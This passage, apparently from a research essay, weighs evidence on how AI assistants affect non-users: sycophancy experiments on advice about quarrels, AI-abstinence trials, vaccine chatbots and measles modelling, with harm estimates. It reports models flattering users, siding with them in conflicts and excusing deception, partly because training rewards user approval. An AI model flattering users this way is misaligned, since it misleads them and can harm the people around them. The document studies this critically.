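An experiment on environmental choices found the opposite pattern. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 576 Americans talk about sustainable shopping with one of four animated characters, talk with a text chatbot, or have no conversation. The characters were a beluga whale, imitations of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actress Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. Before and afterwards, participants chose between two products in each of four categories. Both products cost the same, but one had less packaging.

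Compared with no conversation, all four characters increased the number of low-packaging choices by 0.4 to 0.6 out of four. Only the whale clearly improved environmental attitudes. The other three changed people's choices without reliably changing their stated attitudes, though the estimated effects on attitudes were positive and the experiment may have been too small to confirm them. None of the characters affected willingness to donate to a climate cause or to share information about climate change.

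About two months later, 287 participants came back. Those who had talked with the whale character still made 0.66 more low-packaging choices on average than those who had talked with nobody, but no group had a detectable advantage in attitudes. The change in choices seems to have outlasted the change in attitudes, but the evidence is thin. Participants could have had another session with their character in between, so the result doesn't show how long the effect of a single conversation lasts. The whale also did not clearly outperform the other characters, and participants chose between pictures of products on a screen rather than making real purchases.

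The text chatbot, which most resembles an ordinary assistant, had no effect on choices. It had the same facts about packaging as the characters, so their effect must have depended on the voice, the face or the spoken conversation.

Still, people who said after the first session that they meant to use less energy or eat less meat were more likely to report doing so two months later, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier habits. These are self-reports, and people like to seem consistent. But they fit the ordinary view that a person's attitudes and conduct are related, even if the chatbot that changes attitudes most is not the one that changes conduct most.

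### Two ways to misjudge the harm

Suppose a thousand people each describe a family quarrel to an assistant. The replies change the minds of 200 people, and one in ten of them (20 people) then treat the relative differently. The other 800 keep their opinions, but one in fifty of them (16 people) now act on those opinions because the conversation left them with a plan or a message ready to send. In this invented example, a survey that counted changed opinions would include 180 people whose conduct stayed the same and miss 16 who acted differently.

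If an assistant changes 200 people's attitudes but only 20 of them act differently, someone who treats every changed attitude as a harm will include 180 cases in which conduct stayed the same. The health and Reddit experiments give reason not to assume that changed attitudes lead to changed conduct. A developer who finds that an assistant has made users colder towards their relatives still needs to check whether those users act differently as a result.

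Conversely, unchanged opinions do not show that an assistant is safe. Measuring only changes in opinion misses the 16, who are likely to be people who already held the harmful attitude, just as the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the petition. A landlord who has long distrusted foreign applicants would show no change on a survey after an assistant helped her draft a polite rejection. Strictly speaking, this harm does not come from a changed attitude, but it affects the applicant in the same way.

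The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues is open to the same doubt, because it measured participants' views on basic income, not what they did about them. A large unmeasured effect on conduct seems unlikely there, since the assistant only slipped in an argument and wasn't instructed to ask for action. The doubt is more serious when users ask what to do. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people's uptake of a chatbot's advice rose slightly over repeated sessions.

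The actions in these experiments also took only a minute or, at most, a few pounds. Results like these may not carry over to difficult or frightening decisions, such as leaving a marriage. They may carry over better to neglect, because failing to call a sister or delaying a vaccination another month takes no effort. This is a guess, since none of the experiments measured something people failed to do.

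## What happens to the people around the user

Deciding not to apologize is a failure to act of this kind. Personal advice is also where researchers have come closest to studying non-users, because a quarrel always involves a second person, but they have collected nearly all their evidence from users.

### Advice after a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues first measured how often assistants side with the user. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post. Eleven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

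This figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers allowed the models only two answers, in the wrong or not in the wrong, so a model that answered at random would have scored 50%. Two other tests show more clearly that the models leaned towards the user. Human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of about 3,000 ordinary requests for advice, and the models did so far more often. The researchers also collected 6,560 statements about doing something questionable, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The models approved in 47% of the replies that clearly took a side. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer assistants may flatter less.

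The approval can be hard to recognise. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this unconventional but attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. Their 2025 paper reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, and the version published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third, for a total of 2,405. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum. The flattering reply was GPT-4o's own defence of the person who posted the story. For the critical reply, the researchers had GPT-4o argue for the human verdict in the same style. In the live-chat experiment, 800 people discussed a past conflict of their own for eight rounds with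 an assistant that either took their side or opposed them.

Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged the last three ratings into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship. The table compares people who got the flattering reply with people who got the critical one.

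| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Neither the tone nor the label noticeably changed these effects. The effect was smallest in the experiment most like real use, where the 10% drop was half a point on the seven-point scale. People discussing their own conflict knew the other person and had had time to make up their minds, whereas people who imagined a quarrel had no earlier opinion to defend.

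The live conflicts were also fairly minor. The researchers looked for ambiguous, low-stakes disputes, such as leaving someone out or meddling in someone's business, and turned away 881 of the 1,713 people they recruited, mainly for lack of a matching conflict. A woman about to cut off her sister may be harder to sway than these participants, or easier if she is looking for permission.

Participants rated the flattering replies 9% higher in quality in both original experiments and 15% higher in the added one. They also trusted the flattering assistant more, and in the original experiments were 13% more inclined to return to it. Ratings like these feed into training, which is why Shaoshuai Meng, in a letter to *Science* quoted in Simanaitis Says (2026), calls sycophancy a "predictable by-product" of it. Participants did not seem to notice the slant, since they described the flattering assistant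 as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

### The missing middle

Both assistants in these experiments took a side. In the live chats, the researchers told the critical one to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The flattering one endorsed users about as often as commercial models did at the time, so it, unlike the critical one, is a fair stand-in for a real product.

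Participants wrote a letter to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% of those who got the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the flattering one. The experiments don't show how many would have done so without any advice. If the figure is 50%, the flattering assistant did no damage and the critical one made people more conciliatory. If it is 75%, the flattering assistant accounts for the whole difference.

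An exploratory analysis of the live chats suggests why the two assistants had different effects. The flattering one mentioned the other person less often, and fewer than 10% of its messages encouraged the user to consider that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this narrows users' attention to themselves. The explanation is plausible, but the other assistant was told to condemn the user, so it would naturally bring up whomever the user may have wronged. The comparison therefore doesn't show that flattering replies mention the other person less than balanced ones would.

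*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which 1,099 people used either a flattering or a neutral assistant to think through conflicts with other people. After one conversation, those who used the flattering assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one.

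This result is evidence against the idea that flattery turns users against people they have quarrelled with. It doesn't directly contradict the earlier findings, because users can feel more justified without blaming anyone else more. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. If so, a neutral assistant may be nearly as bad for the sister as a flattering one, and she would benefit only from an assistant that raised her side.

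Cheng and colleagues compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the conflict, but they could also have used the friends a user might otherwise have asked. In their reply to Meng, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, they accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use an assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They say it remains open whether the models would look more or less one-sided when compared with people close to the user.

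### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested what happens when people repeatedly take their problems to an assistant. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no assistant. Those with an assistant were to have 12 conversations over three weeks, each at least seven turns long. They chose from 16 topics, many of which involved doing something questionable to somebody else, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help. All three assistants ran on GPT-4o, and a second step removed validating language from the neutral one's replies.

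Over the three weeks, people with the flattering assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and felt about equally understood by them. But people with the flattering assistant were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They still preferred friends and family, but by 0.37 points less than the neutral group did.

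The researchers think friends seem worse by comparison with a flattering assistant. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the assistant, but in the flattering group this gap was only 0.13 points. A statistical analysis linked about 41% of the drop in satisfaction to the narrower gap. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because the researchers did not assign how well understood people felt.

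A shorter experiment with 592 people fits this account. After one conversation with a flattering assistant, participants expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand their problem (0.18 SD). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked the problem through enough (0.26 SD). Both effects were stronger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners.

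The user's feeling of having talked enough may matter most to a friend, because it removes a reason to call. But users' time with others did not fall over the three weeks, so they either called as often as before or made up the difference with other contact. The drop in their satisfaction with friends was a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale and came from an exploratory measure. The researchers did not test whether less satisfied users also treated their friends worse.

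### The habit of asking an assistant

A change in a user's habits can affect other people even when the user's beliefs stay the same. Suppose a man used to ring his father whenever a tap leaked and now asks an assistant. His father gets fewer calls, even if the advice is excellent and the man thinks no less of him.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested this by taking assistants away. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical purposes. Only 3.2% of the conversations they collected were about relationships or personal reflection. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for fourteen days or for one, using a browser extension that blocked 36 websites. The one-day group was the control, so that everyone had agreed to give up assistants for some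 period.

Compared with the control group, people who gave up assistants for two weeks became less lonely (by 0.10 SD). They reported meeting people in person more often (0.18 SD) and dealt with more people each day (0.15 SD). The average increase in time spent socialising (0.13 SD) could be due to chance, although the gap between the groups widened significantly over the two weeks. Time spent working did not change detectably.

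When the researchers asked the fourteen-day group what had changed, about 42% of the answers described better social interactions, another 42% described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed interactions. In about 8%, people said they had turned to others for help they would normally have got from an assistant, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues.

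Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. This may mean the benefit lasts after people go back to AI, but the fourteen-day group said they were still using it less. Their ChatGPT records were consistent with lower use but did not confirm it.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and someone who has given up ChatGPT for two weeks may expect to become more sociable and answer accordingly. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. Zhao and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for the dropouts, but no adjustment can fully correct for dropouts whose reasons weren't recorded. Nearly one in five of those who finished the fourteen days had used an assistant when they shouldn't have, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it was.

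Unlike the loneliness result, the result on meetings also concerns someone other than the user, because every extra meeting in person includes a second person. It is the closest these experiments come to measuring an effect on non-users, though the researchers did not ask those people whether they welcomed the contact. The father with the tap probably would, but a colleague who has to stop work to answer a question that an assistant could have handled may not.

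A developer can't remove this kind of effect by making replies more honest or balanced, because a perfectly fair assistant would replace the call to the father just as well as a flattering assistant would, and perhaps better. The effect was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts but did not depend on how long people used AI each day, which suggests that an established routine matters more than daily hours.

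### Borrowed wording

Users may also get into the habit of talking to people the way an assistant writes. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) had 97 people at an American university answer five customer complaints with help from GPT-4o. The researchers had told the model to be either warm and empathic or formal. Each participant then talked face to face for about five minutes with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used.

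People who work on the same complaints will share many words whichever version of the assistant they use. The researchers therefore counted the words in each spoken answer that had also appeared in the participant's own chat, and compared this with the number that had appeared in the chat of someone who used the other version. The averages were 3.00 and 2.79, so participants picked up about one extra word from the assistant's style for every five answers.

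In a second experiment, 20 small teams solved puzzles with a voice assistant and tended to adopt its names for the pieces. Both experiments show that an assistant's wording can carry over into conversation between people, at least for a few minutes, but they don't show that it makes anyone kinder or colder. The empathic version exposed many more participants to the word "sorry", for example, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone apologised more sincerely or more often.

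### What users and partners report

Public accounts describe effects that these experiments would miss, though the accounts cannot show how common those effects are. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (Wang and Luppi, 2026) collected 131 posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic communication. People described using it to write apologies, soften complaints and work out what a partner's message meant. One user was already sorry and wanted help saying so without sounding defensive. In such a case, the assistant makes an apology more likely.

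Only 26 of the 131 items came from people on the receiving end. Of these, 24 were about whether the words were really the partner's own, or about a third participant in the relationship whom only one partner knew about. These complaints differ from the sister's. A partner may feel cheated by a considerate message because a machine helped write it, even if the sender's feelings are real and haven't changed. Wang and Luppi searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", and they say their collection probably contains too many hidden and disputed cases.

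*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) includes a Reddit user's account that is closer to the sister's case. The user wrote that people drift away from friends who are trying to help them, because ChatGPT keeps telling them that their own path is right and their friends are the problem. But the user was describing other people and may have been guessing at the cause. Users dealing with trauma or isolation, on the other hand, often valued the same affirmation.

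Interviews also include cases where the people around the user benefit. In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), half of the participants said that AI helped them manage their relationships. After an assistant explained what his parents might have been feeling, one man became more willing to talk to them and grew closer to his family. People who found AI helpful in this way tended to use it less over time, partly because they had learned to manage without it. Others saw little effect on their relationships. These accounts come only from the users, and the man's parents might describe the change differently.

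### From a missing apology to a harm

None of the experiments on flattery or on giving up assistants measured how the other person fared. The imagined quarrels had no other person to ask, and the researchers surveyed only the participant in the live chats, even though another person did exist.

The repair measure also doesn't show whether anyone apologised, since people can agree that they should apologise and never do it. Others apologise to keep the peace, without thinking they were wrong. The letters are closer to actual behaviour because, according to Fortune (2026), people in the live chats addressed theirs to the actual person in the conflict. But writing the letter was a task in the experiment, and the researchers don't report whether anyone sent one.

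Even a real apology may not help the person who receives it. It may come too late or sound grudging, or the other person may no longer care about the quarrel. In other cases, a short message could save a friendship. The average effect on the other person therefore depends on how often an apology would have been welcome, which none of these experiments recorded.

It also matters who was in the wrong. In the imagined quarrels, a crowd of strangers had blamed the user, so anyone who got no apology was probably owed one. Nobody outside the live conflicts had judged them, and the critical assistant condemned the user in every one. Some of the users who became readier to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for, so part of the 10% gap could be needless apologies that the flattering assistant did not encourage.

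Leaving a relationship broken is sometimes right even when the user was at fault. A brother who has asked for no more contact gains nothing from a fourth attempt to make up. A tenant who apologises to a bullying flatmate to keep the peace may make life worse for the third person in the flat. For someone who has left an abusive partner, reconciliation can be dangerous. A measure that counts it as a harm whenever a user becomes less willing to repair a relationship gets all of these cases wrong.

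Despite these doubts, flattering advice probably leaves some people worse off. In many quarrels, both sides are at fault, and an adviser who hears only one side and approves of it will sometimes talk a user out of an apology that the other person would have welcomed. We can only guess how often this happens.

A better experiment would recruit people in pairs, such as siblings or close friends, and randomly assign one person in each pair to a flattering, neutral or more balanced assistant. Some weeks later, the researchers would ask the other person whether there had been a call or an apology and how the relationship was going. Two studies have already used parts of this design. *ASIDE* (2026) had both members of ten couples revisit an old argument with an AI tool, and *SpeakSoftly* (2026) followed people's real conflicts for four weeks, with a questionnaire on the day of each conflict. The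 tools in both studies were built to help couples, so neither study tested an ordinary assistant.

The experiment would also have to be large. By a common rule of thumb, a comparison of two groups has a good chance (80%) of detecting an effect if

people needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect size in SD)²

A study would need 400 people per group to detect an effect of 0.2 SD, about the size of the drop in users' satisfaction. The effect on the other person would probably be smaller, because it depends on what the user does next. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would take 6,400 pairs per group. Both members of each pair would also have to agree to take part, as both partners did in *ASIDE*, and people who are no longer speaking, such as estranged sisters, are unlikely to sign up together.

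## Estimating a harm that is spread over many people

Even if nobody can observe people like the sister directly, it is possible to estimate the harm to them by multiplying its parts:

expected harm = conversations × average change in attitude × change in conduct per unit of attitude × harm per changed act

Take some invented figures for advice about quarrels. People have ten million conversations a week with an assistant about a quarrel. Compared with a better assistant's replies, its replies lower their willingness to apologise by 0.05 SD on average. For every full SD of willingness lost, 20 percentage points fewer people apologise. The replies therefore cost one percentage point of apologies, which comes to

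10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 100,000

missing apologies a week. The fourth factor is how much worse off the average person is for not getting one.

No user would notice the change. Someone who discusses six quarrels a year with the assistant would skip one extra apology about every 17 years, and would have some reason for skipping it at the time.

A developer can count conversations in its own logs, but outsiders mostly rely on polls. One by KFF, an American health policy research organisation, found that a third of adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Researchers have measured the second factor many times, mostly with chatbots told to persuade, but the third only a few times. For quarrels, the fourth factor is the least known, because the experiments on flattering advice did not record what happened to the other person.

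Multiplying averages also assumes that the factors are uncorrelated across people. Suppose the replies shift the feelings of only half of the users, by 0.1 SD, and only half of all users ever act on such feelings. The averages can be the same as before. But if the two halves are the same people, there are 200,000 fewer apologies, and if they don't overlap, the number of apologies doesn't change. The petition experiments were closer to the second case, since opinions and signing mostly changed in different people.

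### One reply and ten million

On average, one reply in 100 prevents an apology, so a single reply will probably do no harm. But training determines how the assistant tends to answer every similar message, so the developer is choosing between policies, and the policy prevents 100,000 apologies a week.

The policy's effect is also much more predictable than that of a single reply. Nobody can tell whether one reply will prevent an apology, but over ten million conversations, if the cases are independent, chance would rarely move the weekly total of prevented apologies by more than about 600 either way. Human advisers give bad advice too, but a thousand friends make different mistakes that partly cancel out, while a single model tends to repeat the same one. Whether an effect too small for anyone to notice matters morally is a separate question.

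An assistant's policy can do more harm than the total its replies would do separately. If one landlord stops answering applicants with foreign names, such an applicant loses an afternoon and rents from somebody else, but he has nowhere to live if every landlord in town has consulted the same assistant and does the same. Infectious diseases also have a threshold past which the harm grows sharply.

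### How the uncertainty multiplies

Suppose each of the four factors could be three times too high or three times too low, and that the errors are independent. If all four erred in the same direction, the product would be wrong by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. Independent errors rarely line up like that. On a logarithmic scale, their combined size grows with the square root of their number:

√4 × log 3 = log 9

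The product could therefore be too high or too low by a factor of about nine. If the best guess is 90,000 people hurt a week, the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to 810,000.

The errors may not be independent. Paid participants are probably more attentive to a chatbot than ordinary users are, which could inflate the estimated changes in both attitude and conduct. The more the errors share a cause, the closer the uncertainty comes to 81-fold.

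The calculation also shows where research would help most. If three factors are each uncertain threefold and the fourth tenfold, the product is uncertain about twentyfold. Learning one of the threefold factors exactly would only reduce this to sixteenfold, but learning the tenfold one would reduce it to less than sevenfold. Another experiment on how far chatbots shift opinions would therefore add little to an estimate for quarrels.

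Not knowing whether the net effect is harmful is a worse problem than not knowing how large it is. Of every hundred apologies that users don't make because an assistant flattered them, perhaps thirty would have mended something and ten would have renewed contact that the other person dreaded. If the true figures are the other way round, the flattery does the people around users more good than harm. Until we know which is right, we can't use the estimate to rank a flattering reply above or below a critical one. Counting more conversations doesn't help, because it scales up the possible net harm and the possible net benefit equally.

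A developer can sometimes work out whether an effect is good or bad by separating the cases. An apology to a sister who keeps asking for a call is probably welcome, and one to a brother who has asked for no more contact probably isn't. Once the developer knows whether the effect is good or bad, a rough estimate of its size is often enough. If two replies serve the user equally well, the one that prevents fewer welcome apologies is better, whether the difference is 10,000 a week or 810,000. The size matters when protecting the sister would leave the user worse off.

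### How many people an experiment would need

The rule of thumb for the size of an experiment on pairs of siblings or friends rounds up a slightly more exact formula:

people needed in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.68 ÷ d²

Here *d* is the effect size in SD. A result counts as significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. The extra 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real.

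The table applies the formula to the two effects on opinions about basic income, and to a hypothetical effect on conduct.

| What the experiment tries to detect | Effect (SD) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| One open conversation's effect on opinions | 0.36 | about 120 |
| Eight weeks of a hidden argument's effect on opinions | 0.034 | about 13,600 |
| The hidden argument's effect on conduct, if 0.3 of it gets that far | 0.010 | about 150,000 |

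The sample size an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect it is trying to detect. If 30% of an effect on attitudes carries over to conduct, an experiment needs about eleven times as many people to detect the effect on conduct.

Velez and colleagues estimated the hidden effect with a standard error of 0.018, even though their main comparison had only 2,566 people, less than a tenth of the number the formula gives. With a single measurement per person, the standard error would have been about 0.04. Most of the gain presumably comes from knowing what participants thought beforehand, which let the researchers adjust for existing differences of opinion. Experiments on conduct seldom have this advantage, because a particular apology or vaccination has no earlier value to subtract.

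A one-point change would be hard to detect in the same experiment. The hidden argument's effect on support for the imagined ballot proposal had a standard error of 1.36 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The hypothetical fall in apologies was also one point. If half of all users would otherwise apologise, detecting a fall to 49% would take about 39,000 people per group.

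### What a larger sample does not solve

A company with ten million conversations a week has more than enough users to run such an experiment by randomly giving some of them a different version of the assistant. But it would not see the apologies, because its records contain what users typed and nothing about what their sisters did afterwards or whether the sisters minded.

Effects also spread from person to person, which distorts the comparison between groups. If a woman with the flattering assistant picks a fight with a sister in the control group, both end up worse off, and researchers measure no difference between them. Researchers can reduce the problem by assigning whole classes or towns to one version, so that most people who influence each other are in the same group.

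This needs more participants, because people in the same town resemble each other and each one adds less information. The sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (participants per town − 1) × correlation within towns

With 500 participants in each town and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about six, which raises the number of people per group from 150,000 to 900,000.

Asking users what they did is cheaper than observing them, but parents who have just been urged by a chatbot to vaccinate know which answer the researchers hope for. If they exaggerate and the control group doesn't, the experiment will show a change in behavior that didn't happen, and a larger sample will make that false result more convincing.

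Without random assignment, differences between AI users and non-users may reflect who chooses to use AI. In a May 2026 poll of 2,480 American adults, KFF (2026) asked about the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine has been proven to cause autism. Among people who used AI for health advice at least weekly, 35% thought the claim was probably or definitely true, compared with 20% of those who never used it for that purpose. The association remained after KFF adjusted for age, race and ethnicity, education and party.

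Distrust of doctors, rather than chatbots, may explain the 15-point gap, because people who distrust doctors may be more likely both to believe the claim and to ask a chatbot instead. KFF also found that people without a trusted doctor or other provider were more likely to believe vaccine myths. The poll is consistent with chatbots spreading the myth, having no effect, or even correcting it for some users who would otherwise believe it.

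### Vaccination advice: from conversation to clinic

Vaccination is a better subject for an estimate than quarrels, because models of infection supply the last factor and vaccination records can show what parents did. Several trials have randomly assigned parents to chatbots that encouraged vaccination, but it would be hard to justify assigning parents to one that discouraged it. An estimate of harm therefore has to assume that bad replies can lower vaccination about as much as good ones raise it.

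The trial closest to the case of the father who puts off his son's measles vaccination is *Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent*. It randomly assigned 180 hesitant American parents to either a briefing and a chatbot interview about the MMR vaccine or a briefing and a chat about car seats. The first group's intention to vaccinate ended up about one point higher on a seven-point scale. The trial didn't record whether any parents went on to vaccinate their children, and it can't separate the chatbot's effect from the briefing's.

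Two larger trials measured conduct, both concerning the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a virus that causes almost all cervical cancers. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK to one of four groups. Two groups talked for at least three minutes with a version of GPT-4o that encouraged vaccination and had been given the parent's main reason against it. A third group read official health leaflets, and the fourth got nothing.

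The leaflets raised parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating by 0.53 SD, the ordinary chatbot by 0.48 SD, and a chattier version of the chatbot by 0.33 SD. After 45 days, only the leaflets still had a detectable effect, of 0.17 SD, and none of the three had measurably raised the number of parents who said they had vaccinated.

This could mean that the changed intentions did not lead to more vaccinations, but the trial was too small to tell. By day 45, about 82 parents had reported a vaccination, roughly 9% of those still answering. With about 225 parents left in each group, the sample-size formula implies that a chatbot would have had to raise the vaccination rate by at least seven or eight percentage points, nearly doubling it, for the trial to reliably detect the effect. Booking and attending an appointment can also take longer than 45 days.

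Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*. They randomly assigned 180 school classes in China, with 2,671 parents in the final analysis, to either two weeks' access to a vaccine chatbot or the usual health promotion. In the chatbot group, 7.1% of parents had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other group. But the groups did not differ detectably in how parents' willingness to vaccinate or confidence in the vaccine changed.

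Most of the 7.1% were bookings that parents reported themselves, and the vaccine most of them wanted often had a waiting list of six months or more. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group (1.3%) and one in the other (0.1%). The researchers sent the chatbot group a reminder every four days, and the reminders alone may have prompted some parents to act. Some classes in the two groups shared a school, though, and if their pupils talked to each other, the trial would have understated the effect.

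Practical help may partly explain why the results differed. The Chinese chatbot could tell parents what the vaccine cost, where to get it and how to book, and 49% of its group consulted a health professional, compared with 18% of the other group. In the petition experiments, help with signing also produced more signatures than facts about the issue did.

The two trials are a problem for the product formula, though. A calculation based on changes in willingness would predict a large effect on conduct in the first trial and hardly any in the second. It is safer to merge the second and third factors into one, the change in conduct per conversation, and measure that directly.

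### From a missed vaccination to a case of measles

The last factor depends heavily on how many other people are immune. Suppose one measles patient would infect 15 others in a population with no immunity, and that the vaccine works perfectly. With 95% of people vaccinated, a patient infects 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 others on average, and an outbreak dies out after about four cases. With 92.5% vaccinated, a patient infects 1.125 others on average, so an outbreak can keep growing. Coverage in American kindergartens is near 92.5%, below the 95% threshold for herd immunity, according to *Non-medical exemptions and state-level variation in kindergarten MMR vaccination coverage*.

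Small changes in vaccination near the threshold therefore have large effects. Scimex's *Low vaccination rates could help eliminated diseases return* describes a simulation of the United States over 25 years that projected more than 850,000 measles cases at current vaccination rates, but fewer than 6,000 with 5% more vaccination. CIDRAP's *'On the precipice of disaster'* reports that the same simulation projected 11.1 million cases with 10% less vaccination.

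In *The health and economic repercussions of declining MMR coverage*, Wells, Pandey and colleagues (2026) modelled a fall in vaccination coverage of five percentage points over five years among children aged 0 to 6. The model projected 17,232 measles cases a year by 2030, 36 deaths and $1.5 billion in annual costs. For 2025, at existing coverage, it estimated 2,181 cases, five deaths and $244 million in costs (CIDRAP, *2025 measles resurgence carries estimated $244 million price tag*).

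The United States has roughly 26 million children in this age group, so five points are about 1.3 million children. Dividing the extra harm among them gives, for each year,

- one extra case of measles for about 85 unvaccinated children
- one extra death for about 42,000
- about $1,000 in costs for each unvaccinated child

Nearly all of the patients are non-users, since the unvaccinated children took no part in the conversation either. People who never get ill pay much of the cost. In the 2025 estimate, about two-thirds of the cost was for tracing contacts, testing and other work to contain outbreaks, and only 3% was for medical care.

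These are averages over the whole decline, in which the first missed vaccinations do less harm than the last. They also don't show differences between places. In *Modeling the Impact of MMR Vaccination Strategies on Measles Outbreaks in Texas*, Bi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) simulated one infected person arriving in each county. When they lowered coverage by 5%, the outbreak in Walker County grew from 14 to 16 cases per 1,000 residents, and the one in Gaines County, where only 82% of kindergarten pupils had the vaccine to begin with, reached 21. An assistant usually doesn't know which county the father lives in.

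Even this factor, the best known in the chain, is very uncertain. Wells and colleagues give a range of 9,177 to 26,428 cases for 2030, with an even chance that the true number falls within it. Krisberg (2017) describes an earlier model by Nathan Lo and Peter Hotez in which a drop in coverage of about the same size led to 150 cases, about a hundredth of the newer figure. Lo and Hotez counted only children aged 2 to 11, which explains part of the gap.

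### The estimate

The first two figures here are guesses. Suppose two million American parents a year ask an assistant whether their child should have the MMR vaccine, and its replies are too accommodating of their doubts. Compared with a better assistant, they leave half a percentage point more of the children unvaccinated. That is less than half of the difference that Hou and colleagues confirmed from records, in a trial with a chatbot built for the purpose. The estimate is then

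2,000,000 × 0.005 ÷ 85 ≈ 120

extra cases of measles a year for as long as those 10,000 children stay unvaccinated, with about one extra death every four years and $10 million a year in costs. If the assistant goes on answering in the same way, each year adds another 10,000 children.

If the number of parents is uncertain threefold in either direction, and the other two factors tenfold each, the product is uncertain by roughly thirtyfold. The true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 3,700 cases a year. That range is too wide for a developer to decide how much inconvenience to users would be worth accepting to prevent the harm.

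The estimate does allow us to rank replies, because there is little doubt that a missed MMR vaccination makes other people more likely to be infected, apart from the few cases where a child can't safely have the vaccine for medical reasons. If two replies answer the father's questions equally well, the one that makes him more likely to book the appointment is better at either end of the range.

However, he only planned to delay vaccination, which does less harm than refusing it. At a rate of one extra case a year for every 85 unvaccinated children, about a thousand one-month delays would cause one case. If measles is already spreading in his town, far fewer delays would cause one.

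## Whether harms that pass through a user's own choices should count

The father who puts off his son's measles vaccination chooses to do so freely, and he could have asked a doctor. If a baby then catches measles from his son, many people would blame the father, not the assistant. A long tradition in philosophy and law supports them, holding that a speaker is not responsible for what a listener freely chooses to do. If that is right about assistants, then the missed apologies and measles cases are harms that users cause, and a developer may ignore them.

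### Scanlon's principle

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon gave the best-known version of this view in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972). He argued that two kinds of harm cannot justify a law against speech: the harm people suffer by coming to believe something false, and the harm done by people who acted because the speech led them to think the act worth doing. The sister's lost calls and the baby's infection are both of the second kind.

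Scanlon's argument starts from the powers that citizens could grant a state while still seeing themselves as autonomous and rational. Godfrey-Smith (2026) explains in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy* that such a person regards herself as "sovereign" in deciding what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting, though she knows that she will make mistakes and never have all the information she needs. She can accept laws that tell her what to do, because she can obey a law while thinking it foolish. But she would not let the state keep an argument from her because it might convince her, since the state would then be judging the argument for her. If she acts badly on what she has heard, the state can punish the act.

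The principle rules out only one type of reason for restricting speech. A state may still stop a speech that blocks traffic. It may also ban a recipe for home-made nerve gas, because a recipe supplies the means to do harm, not a reason for doing it. Similarly, the principle would cover an assistant that gives a landlord reasons to distrust foreign applicants, but probably not one that writes her a program to filter out their names. Scanlon also allowed an exception for near-catastrophes, but Cohen-Almagor (2019) criticises him in *Racism and hate speech* for leaving it vague.

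### Mill's corn dealer

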